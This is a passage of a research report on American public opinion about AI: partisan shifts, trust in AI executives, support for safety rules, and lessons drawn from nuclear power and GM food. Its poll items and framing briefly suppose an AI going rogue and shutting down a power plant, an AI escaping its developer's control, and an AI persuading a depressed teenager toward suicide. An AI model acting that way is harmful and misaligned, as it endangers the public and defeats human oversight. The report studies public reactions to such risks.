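For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a January 2026 report from the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. About 70% said they should if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 58% if it made a major error in a legal case. Voters seem to take a public disaster as seriously as the death of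 a child when the harm is specific.

### Whom people believe

The same survey, which reached almost 6,200 Americans, included the Institute for Family Studies' test of unattributed statements:

| Speaker | What the statement claims | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must develop moral judgment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
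| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape and build the most AI infrastructure | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Respondents didn't know who made each statement, so the results measure reactions to the statements, not trust in the speakers. The pope's statement is also the easiest to accept, because it calls for good character and proposes no law. None of the five statements is about losing control of AI, so the test can't show whose warnings about that danger would be convincing.

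AI executives appear to be unconvincing sources of warnings about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 45% had none, and 3% had a lot. People often believe a warning that goes against the speaker's interests, but an executive who says a product could end the world may seem to be advertising its power. One reader replied to the founder's post that a movement focused only on extinction would help AI companies with their "marketing hype." Distrust can't fully explain the Engagious result, however, since liberals found the executives' warnings fairly convincing. Conservatives may also have been influenced by Sacks and others who call the alarm exaggerated.

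The same distrust makes people more willing to regulate the companies. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), which used a national survey from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions. People who saw more risk, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to favor slowing or banning advanced AI. People who are not convinced by an executive's warning that AI is dangerous may therefore still support outside oversight because they distrust executives.

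Researchers could test whether the messenger matters by giving randomly chosen groups the same account of the Hugging Face break-in, attributed to an AI executive, an independent engineer, a religious leader or nobody. If every version were equally persuasive, campaigners could stop looking for the right spokesperson and look for well-documented cases.

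## Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Republicans and Democrats increasingly differ in how they feel about AI, but they still want much the same rules for it. That agreement matters because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which neither party usually has alone. A rule that only one party's voters want will probably fail.

### How the parties traded places

Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap was about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found the parties equally concerned in June 2025. By June 2026 Democrats were more concerned, according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI*, which came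 out that September. The table gives the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% | Republicans by about 15 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats by 7 |

Since 2023, concern about AI has risen ten points among Democrats and fallen ten points among Republicans. These changes cancel out, so Park reported the same national total, 52%, in both 2023 and 2026.

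The Democrats' lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole June 2026 sample. If each party made up a little under half of the sample, the margin of error for the gap between them is about 4 points.

Democrats also began to worry about AI long before Trump returned to office. Their concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president, and by 10 in the next three years, so dislike of Trump can't explain most of the increase.

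### Where the parties differ most

The widest partisan gaps come from September 2026, when Trump and the AI companies argued in public about a slowdown. In YouGov's poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll a week later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, Labow reports.

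The parties disagree less about whether AI is risky than about how risky it is. A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw at least some risk to society, and the university called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue." YouGov's September figures show a difference between the parties that the Wisconsin figures don't, because YouGov's count only people who chose the strongest answer.

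The gap on pace was smaller earlier in the year. It was 9 points in early May (YouGov, 2026), 5 points three weeks later (YouGov, 2026), and 12 points in July (YouGov).

| Source | Date (2026) | Democrats: "too fast" | Republicans: "too fast" | Gap | All adults with no view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | 9 | 0% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 | 12% |
| YouGov | July | 68% | 56% | 12 | 11% |
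| Labow | September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 | 1% |

Undecided answers lower the "too fast" share, so the fairest comparisons are between polls with similar figures in the last column. From early May to late September, the share fell by 14 points among Republicans and 1 among Democrats. From late May to July, it fell by 10 points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats, and rose by 6 among independents. The gap between the parties therefore widened mostly because the Republican share fell.

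That fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. AP-NORC and YouGov used different kinds of samples. If YouGov reached about 500 Republicans each time, the margin of error for a change in their answers is more than 6 points.

Republicans have also come to view AI companies more favorably than Democrats do. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of well-known American brands, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap has also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap is only 1 point, perhaps because the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

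In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to worry that someone in their household would lose a job to AI (61% versus 47%), according to Konduparty (2026).

The largest reversal is in who doubts the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share with little or no confidence in two institutions:

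| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends partly on who is president. It fell among Democrats and rose somewhat among Republicans when Trump took over from Biden. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Even with their own party in the White House, most Republicans doubted in 2026 that the government could regulate AI effectively.

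### Nearly the same rules

The gaps between the parties mostly shrink when pollsters ask about specific rules. The table shows six of the 15 measures that the AI Policy Institute compared by party in its June poll.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
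| Government-led safety standards | 67% | 61% |
| National security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |

The gap between Republican and Democratic support was 6 points or less on 13 of the 15 measures, and the widest, on export controls, was 11. Democrats were more supportive when a measure stressed government leadership or international cooperation, and Republicans were more supportive when it stressed security. Because the gaps run in both directions, the parties' average support differs by about a tenth of a point across the 14 measures for which the Institute gives each party's figure.

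An opt-in sample can hide party differences, because careless respondents give the same answers whatever party they claim to belong to. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since 61% of Democrats in the same sample were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of Republicans. CTech's *Trump’s AI embrace faces backlash from his own base* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a January poll by Public First for the Financial Times. In that poll, 75% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were concerned about AI's development, but the parties were closer on regulation, with 81% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans saying AI should be regulated.

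Republicans are less likely than other Americans to say the government has done too little about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 53% of Republicans held that view, against 65% of all adults. If Republicans were two fifths of the sample, everyone else averaged 73%, 20 points higher. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* relies on the same survey but wrongly reports that the parties hardly differ on this question. It puts them 65 to 76 points apart on most other issues. People may answer by judging the current government, so Republicans may be defending Trump's record as much as opposing new rules.

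### Why feelings can divide when policies don't

The gap between the parties in support for a rule depends on how much they differ in worry about AI and how much worry affects support. Suppose 85% of worried people and 70% of everyone else want mandatory testing, regardless of party. If the share of worried people is 9 points higher in one party, support for testing will be about 1.4 points higher in that party (9% × 15). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that enthusiasm for AI and support for regulating it are largely separate opinions, so the actual effect of worry on support may well be small.

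Republicans and Democrats can also support the same rule for different reasons. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to prioritize innovation, workers and human control of AI. Republicans care more about competing with other countries, and Democrats care more about the environment. A Republican who wants to keep American models out of China's hands and a Democrat who distrusts OpenAI might both vote for security testing.

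Those other priorities could still split the coalition if a bill included them. But even on the environment, the parties are less divided over AI than over older industries. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a 2025 poll by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found a 13-point partisan gap in concern about AI and a larger gap for every other industry.

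### Whether voters are following their leaders

If cues from leaders are shaping opinion, Republicans should have moved toward Trump's position once he took one. After returning to office in January 2025, he lifted Biden's AI restrictions and promoted Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project. In December 2025 he signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws his administration considers burdensome. In September 2026 he rejected a slowdown.

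Some of the evidence fits the idea that Republicans are following Trump on AI. Republican concern about AI fell by 9 points between Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys, although that period includes more than a year before Trump took office. Republican answers about the pace of AI development moved further in 2026, while Democratic answers barely changed. The gap between the parties is also widest on the danger of AI and the speed of its development, the subjects on which Trump has been most vocal.

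Republicans and Democrats differ little on whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Six months after Trump's order against state AI laws, only 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar such laws, compared with 16% of Democrats.

One reason may be that Republican leaders disagree, so voters who want to follow the party on AI have no single position to adopt. According to CTech, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has criticized efforts to restrict the states and "let Big Tech write the rules," and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, is promoting AI legislation that the White House opposes. Steve Bannon, who once managed Trump's campaign, has also led efforts to block some AI bills in Congress.

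Another reason is that poll questions usually leave out who supports a proposal. When YouGov asked about statements adapted from Pope Leo XIV's writing on AI without naming him, people who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with them at similar rates. A real bill has sponsors, opponents and perhaps a veto threat. The small party gaps on rules therefore reflect what people want before party loyalty affects their answers, and probably understate the division that a fight in Congress would create.

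Changes in who belongs to each party could also produce these shifts without anyone changing their mind. If Republicans who dislike AI stop calling themselves Republicans, the remaining Republicans will be more favorable to it on average. Young people lean Democratic and have grown more worried about AI, so age may explain some of the rise in worry among Democrats. Pew could check both explanations because it surveys the same panel repeatedly and knows its members' ages.

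Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, but the gap mostly reflects differences in education. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used Gallup's survey of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. Among workers with similar education, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Among those who also worked in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI more.

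A party gap in AI use can come entirely from differences in education. Suppose 40% of workers with degrees and 15% of those without use AI frequently, regardless of party, and that 60% of working Democrats and 40% of working Republicans have degrees. Then 30% of working Democrats and 25% of working Republicans will use AI frequently.

Education and occupation are weaker explanations for beliefs about losing work to AI. The parties did not differ significantly on this through 2025, but a 4.2-point gap had appeared by early 2026. Bloom and Makridis think the parties' beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than people's working lives can explain.

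### Voters who trust neither party

When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, according to Labow. Fortune reports that 67% disapprove of how Trump has dealt with AI, while 31% approve.

Forcing people to choose a party on AI hides how many trust neither, but it hardly affects the balance between the parties. In an April Fox News poll, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans, so nearly everyone picked a party. In AP-NORC's poll, only 44% did. Among those who picked one, 53% chose the Democrats in the Fox News poll and 52% in AP-NORC's.

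Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In December 2025, Fox News found that 28% would leave it to the technology industry, 26% to state governments, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president. This disagreement could delay a law even if the parties continue to agree on what it should require.

Distrust gives politicians in either party an opportunity to campaign on AI. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative policy institute, told the Financial Times that a Democrat who did so could "wipe the floor" with a Republican opponent, because voters see Republicans as close to the industry. Such a campaign could make AI matter more in elections, but it could also lead Republicans to see regulation as a Democratic cause. The experiment in which a politician's statements about AI reduced polarization doesn't resolve this question, because it didn't compare the parties.

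### Signs of a hardened division

If the parties were dividing over AI policy, one of them should become less supportive of nearly every rule, including security rules. The average gap between the parties across a list like the AI Policy Institute's would then grow from close to zero to 10 or 20 points in the same direction. The share of Republicans who say AI is moving "too fast," now 54%, would fall well below half.

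If AI is becoming a party issue, the gap between the parties' voters should also open first among people who follow politics closely, since they hear their leaders' positions soonest. If the gap is just as wide among people who ignore politics, age, jobs or personal experience are more likely causes. Another sign would be a fall in the share of people who trust neither party on AI, especially if most of those who changed their minds came to trust the party they already vote for.

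An experiment could detect earlier whether opinion is hardening along party lines. Researchers would describe the same AI testing bill to randomly chosen groups as Trump's proposal, as a Democratic senator's, or without naming a sponsor. If naming a sponsor changes support by only a few points, people probably hold their views on testing for their own reasons. If it changes support by 20 points, the agreement in today's polls could disappear within weeks of a bill reaching the Senate floor.

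A slower test will come when the presidency next changes parties. Doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI should then switch sides again, as they did after 2024. If feelings about AI itself switch too, they mostly reflected people's opinion of the president. If Democrats are still the more worried party under a Democratic president, the divide will have lasted after the political conditions that helped widen it changed.

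## Public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified food

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food, which is made from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly, both met years of public opposition. People often cite them when arguing about where worry over AI might lead. Andreessen treats nuclear power as a useful industry that fear destroyed. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development take encouragement from Europe, which stopped approving new GM crops for several years. Public opposition was not the only cause in either case. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which usually gets the blame, and Europe's halt depended on rules that let a few governments block approvals for everyone.

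### Polls before and after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and killed nobody, but it caused a national scare. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed more than forty polls in *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. The review tracks the reaction using the Harris poll, which regularly asked whether Americans favored building more nuclear plants. Before the accident, supporters led opponents by 26 points. The lead shrank to 1 point shortly afterward and recovered to 19 by August. It disappeared in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980.

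Views on safety barely changed. In the week after the accident, 30% of respondents told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe," up from 28% the previous October.

One reason for the mild reaction may be that opinion had begun to turn earlier. In October 1978, Harris found for the first time that most Americans (56%) opposed a nuclear plant in their own community. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* and the trend figures in Gallup (2026) supply readings from before and after:

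| Date | Pollster | Opposed a local nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | Gallup | 45% |
| October 1978 | Harris | 56% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | Gallup | 60% |
| June 1986, after Chernobyl | Gallup | 73% |
| March 2001 | Gallup | 63% |
| March 2007 | Gallup | 59% |
| March 2026 | Gallup | 53% |

Opposition rose 15 points between 1976 and April 1979. If the Harris and Gallup questions are comparable, about 11 of those points came before the accident. Gallup changed its question between 1986 and 2001, so the new wording may explain part of the later fall.

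Wording mattered a great deal in these polls, as it does in polls on AI. Between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a moratorium on new plants until the safety questions were answered. But only 21% to 26% would have disapproved of new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards, and 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant for good. Most people seem to have wanted safer reactors, and they accepted either a pause or new construction depending on which one the pollster linked to safety.

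The effect of the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is harder to assess. The sociologist Eugene Rosa studied the longest poll series, but two accounts of his work disagree. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argues that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl turned them into firm opponents. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports Rosa's view that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, along with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Gallup's local question can't show which account is right, because its readings of 60% and 73% are seven years apart. If the IEEE Spectrum account is right, fear of nuclear weapons spread to power plants, and the industry could have done little about it.

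Support for nuclear power has since recovered. On Gallup's separate question about using nuclear energy for electricity, 62% were in favor in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025 (Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and the earlier Gallup article). Gallup attributed the dip to cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. In March 2026, 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, the highest share since Gallup began asking in 2013 (Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026)). The parties differed less on nuclear power than on any other energy source in the survey.

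### Why an accident without deaths frightened people

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues offered an explanation at about that time. They asked experts, students, and members of the League of Women Voters and of a business and community club to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies. The students and the League's members ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings tracked estimates of annual deaths, while other people's ratings depended more on the kind of danger.

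Slovic's group asked participants to rate hazards on nine scales, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether it could kill many at once. Two factors accounted for most of the variation. Dread was the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity was the sense that it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread mattered more, and people who dreaded a hazard also wanted stricter regulation of it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of nearly every scale.

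People learn nothing new about trains from a fatal crash, but a reactor accident that kills nobody can still suggest to them that the operators don't understand the reactor. This helps explain the public reaction to Three Mile Island.

Whether people see an event that way also depends on how the subject is already being discussed. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) traced coverage of nuclear power from 1945 in television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns. They sorted it into "packages," each a central idea with its own images and slogans. For two decades, the package that presented nuclear power as progress had almost no rivals. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the press gave it little attention.

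By 1979, rival interpretations had taken hold, including that nuclear power was a runaway technology and that the industry answered to nobody. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how these interpretations dominated after Three Mile Island. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare," and the press looked for faulty construction and poor management elsewhere.

Gamson and Modigliani saw media coverage and public opinion as developing side by side, with people combining what they read with their own experience and conversations, rather than the media dictating opinion. This fits the polls, in which local opposition had passed 50% before the accident made nuclear power front-page news. Their study can't measure how much coverage and opinion influenced each other, because it has no group of people who missed the coverage.

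### What stopped American reactors

The dates of reactor orders and cancellations are evidence against blaming the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for the decline of US nuclear power. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gives the same figure for cancellations from 1960 to 2010.

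They think slowing demand was one of the main causes. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, then by about 3% after the oil shocks. A utility that began a ten-year project expecting 7% growth would have planned for demand to nearly double. Demand would have risen by only about a third, leaving the utility with almost 50% more capacity than it needed. Utilities usually keep 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires. This margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed above 30% until at least 1984.

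The other problem was financial. Interest rates peaked at around 20% just after the Three Mile Island accident, and reactors cost a great deal before they earn anything. Some companies had begun building with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 law also opened the power market to independent producers. Utilities could pass cost overruns on to customers, but the independent producers' investors had to bear them. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without a similar accident.

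This evidence is stronger against blaming the accident than against blaming public opposition, which began earlier. Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, a newsletter essay critical of blanket enthusiasm for technology, argues that activists in the 1970s pushed regulation to the point where nuclear power no longer made economic sense. If so, opposition contributed to the high costs. But in the mid-1970s, supporters outnumbered opponents three to one in the Harris poll. Any effect on costs at that time came from an organized minority, whose influence would not have shown up in a poll of the whole public.

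Unlike Koomey and Hultman, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. That estimate is not evidence that the industry would have kept growing without the accident, and reactor orders suggest it would not have.

Public support was not enough to make reactors affordable. In 2010, 62% of Americans favored nuclear energy, and companies were planning dozens of new reactors. They finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at more than double the original estimate.

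Neglect of public concern probably explains the loss of trust in nuclear power better than excessive caution does. Alvin Weinberg, a pioneer of the industry, wrote in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question we missed rather badly in the very early days." Rosa writes that the industry had promised safe operation, cheap electricity and easy disposal of waste. Koomey and Hultman think it lost credibility because it had assured Americans that such an accident couldn't happen. Demand and cost explain the collapse in reactor orders better than neglect or caution does.

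### Austria and Germany

Austrians decided by referendum on November 5, 1978, whether to open their country's first nuclear plant, which the government had already built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. They rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant never opened. Some voters mainly wanted to defeat Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted he would resign if the plant lost, so the result only partly reflected opinion on nuclear power.

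Other countries reacted to Three Mile Island in different ways. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* compares polls in five of them. Opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden and changed little in Japan and West Germany. In France it may have fallen, although 76% of the French regarded the accident as serious or catastrophic.

Germany nevertheless became the best-known country to give up nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months of the March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, when 59% of Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the exit was a mistake.

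The complaint about excessive caution is strongest in the German case. The companies had already built the reactors, so construction costs were no longer a reason to close them, and the country was still burning coal. The contrary reading is that decades of protest had warned governments, and that extending the reactors' lives despite that opposition left the policy vulnerable to the next accident. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the influence of protest on the German exit at 10% to 30%, which is one author's judgment and not a measurement.

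### Europe's halt on GM crops

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of genetic modification. *Go Mobilize*, a history on the same forum, dates the change to 1996. Its author consulted six historians and has taken part in AI protests. In March 1996, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. GM crops arrived in Europe the same month, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997.

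Mad cow disease and cloning had nothing to do with GM food, but many people had just learned that officials could be wrong about what was safe to eat, and press coverage of the subject became more hostile as it increased. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

George Gaskell and colleagues analyzed the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, for more than a decade. Their 1999 comparison with the United States found that Americans trusted their food regulators much more than Europeans trusted theirs. Ignorance was a poor explanation for Europe's greater opposition, since Europeans did better than Americans on questions about basic genetics. In their 2010 report, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by three to one across the Union, and supporters were not a majority in any country. Medical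 uses of biotechnology were much more popular. Patients could see what a new drug was for, while the first GM crops mostly helped farmers and seed companies and gave shoppers slightly lower prices at best.

Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. In June 1999, five countries with enough combined votes to block new approvals said they would do so. Monsanto, the leading seed company, had spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998, to little effect.

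The halt lasted until 2004, when new rules took effect. Companies now need a safety assessment before selling a GM food. They must also trace it through the supply chain and label any ingredient that is more than 0.9% GM. The Union resumed approvals, but mostly for imports such as animal feed. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation without giving a safety reason, and more than half have done so. *Go Mobilize* puts the area of GM crops in Europe in 2018 at under 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

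Europe therefore got both better rules and something close to a permanent halt on growing GM crops. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that gene-edited plants, which have small changes to their own DNA, fall under the GM law. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to loosen the rules and treat many of these plants much like conventional ones, with labels on the seeds but not on the food.

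### Labels in the United States

Americans ate GM food for years without much protest, but in a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% wanted labels on food with GM ingredients.

William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University tested that demand the same year by asking about it in three ways, and the results depended on how much the question suggested. When asked an open question about what information was missing from food labels, 7% of people mentioned genetic modification. When asked to rate its importance, 59% called it very or extremely important. When asked directly whether the government should require GM labels, 73% said yes. An Oklahoma State University survey in 2015 found that about 80% wanted mandatory labels on food containing DNA, though nearly all food contains it.

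In November 2012, California voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. A September poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% support. Food and seed companies then spent about $45 million against the measure, around five times what its supporters spent, and told voters that labels would raise grocery bills by hundreds of dollars a year. By late October support had fallen to 44%, and the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%.

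This shift is much larger than those a single message produced in the experiments on AI. The campaign repeated its message for weeks, close to the vote, and gave people a price to weigh against a label that few had been thinking about. The AI polls that name only a vague downside of safety don't give people a specific tradeoff to weigh. Support for safety testing may be firmer than support for labels, because more people think AI could hurt them, but no campaign of that size has tried to reduce it.

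Vermont passed a labeling law anyway, and it took effect in July 2016. Later that month, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode state labels, much as preemption would override state AI laws. The federal law requires companies to disclose GM ingredients but lets them do so with a code that shoppers have to scan with a phone.

Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country and found that opposition to GM food fell by about 19% in Vermont after GM labels appeared on food there. Food companies had feared that shoppers would see the labels as warnings. The study covered one small state for a short time, but the result suggests that people may be less suspicious of something they can choose to avoid.

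There is a fairly strong case that Europe was too cautious about the health risks of GM food. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But regulators and companies introduced GM foods without labels, with little benefit to shoppers, just after a food scandal. This probably did much to create the public distrust that kept the ban on cultivation in place long after the evidence on safety had improved.

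### What carries over to AI

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology focus on weapons and treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into early development, security strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules, with no category for public opinion. The usual objection to the comparison is that AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one use. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it shows which policies won't transfer.

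People who apply this history to public opinion on AI tend to focus on accidents. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, warns that one large AI disaster could undermine trust and stall the industry. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* also expects such events to move opinion, but notes that the AI industry may by then be powerful enough to block new laws.

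The 1979 polls suggest that a single accident has less effect than this. Supporters of nuclear power regained nearly half of their lost lead within a year, and the lasting shift in opinion had started before the accident. The Hugging Face break-in looks similar so far, since Quinnipiac found no rise afterward in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm their daily lives. The European history also shows that the decisive event can come from outside the industry, so a scandal over social media or electricity prices could deepen distrust of AI even if no AI system fails.

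Slovic's two factors may help explain why Americans answer questions about AI so differently. A chatbot is familiar, and people choose when to use it. An AI system that escapes its developer's control would be a new, involuntary and possibly catastrophic risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies Slovic's method to AI and notes that earlier research regularly found that people who consider a technology useful also tend to think it safe. AI fits this pattern only partly, because in Quinnipiac's March poll the people who claimed the most knowledge of AI were among the most excited and the most worried.

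The greatest difference from both older cases is that most Americans already use AI. Europeans who refused GM food could buy non-GM food at about the same price, and utilities that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas. Someone who gave up AI would lose a tool with no close substitute. This supports the argument in Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* that opponents of new technology usually lose because the people who gain outnumber them. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, never had more than a few thousand active members in an industry of up to a million workers.

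But most of Transformer's examples are machines and media that spread despite opposition, and they don't include nuclear power or GM food. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) puts the Luddites at one end of the range and nuclear power at the other. Transformer also concedes that AI threatens lawyers, writers and other professionals, who have far more political influence than textile workers had.

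Daily use protects existing AI products from public opposition better than it protects future ones. After Three Mile Island, Americans kept their working reactors but stopped starting new ones. *Go Mobilize* makes the same point about a pause, which could limit the training of future models without taking away the ones people use. New data centers are also vulnerable to opposition, as voters showed in November's ballot measures. Gallup asked about data centers in the same words it uses for nuclear plants. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a local data center and 53% a local nuclear plant, with 48% and 34% strongly opposed. Data centers were about as unpopular in 2026 as nuclear plants were just after Chernobyl, although the 1986 question was worded differently.

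Some of the comparison in *Go Mobilize* is out of date. It said that the release of ChatGPT had hardly changed opinion, but Pew's figures later showed that concern jumped after the release. It also said that campaigners' main handicap was a lack of political allies, but Sanders has since introduced a bill to stop data center construction, and Amodei has called for slower development.

European campaigners against GM food needed to win over only a few governments, because those governments could hold up approvals for the whole Union. An American state still can't do that, and an AI developer that dislikes California's rules can train its models in Texas. *Efficacy of AI Activism* credits protest with 30% to 50% of the influence behind Europe's GM halt, and adds that none of the successful movements faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying.

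The comparison with AI is closest on trust. The blogger Gruber (2026) quotes an essay by Jim Prosser, who argues that disasters killed nuclear power, but that the industry had spent two decades talking over the public and had no trust to draw on when they came. The dates of the cancellations contradict the claim that disasters killed nuclear power. Prosser's point about trust fits AI companies fairly well, since most Americans distrust the companies' leaders. He thinks AI executives repeat the nuclear industry's mistake when they respond to worries about jobs and children's homework by talking about civilization.

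Vermont's experience suggests that a visible rule might help the industry more than better messaging. The AI Policy Institute's poll also supports this, since AI guardrails made voters less likely to want to ban a local data center. If independent testing had a similar effect on opinion, it would slow AI companies a little but make the public less likely to force them to stop later.

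## Whether majority opinion becomes law

Most Americans support mandatory safety tests for AI, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring them. Popular proposals can stall like this because American lawmaking gives opponents many places to stop a bill. It has to get through committees, pass both chambers, usually win 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and avoid or override a presidential veto. If a popular bill had an 80% chance of getting through each of five such stages, it would become law about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

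### How often majorities get their way

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific changes to national policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. When about 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

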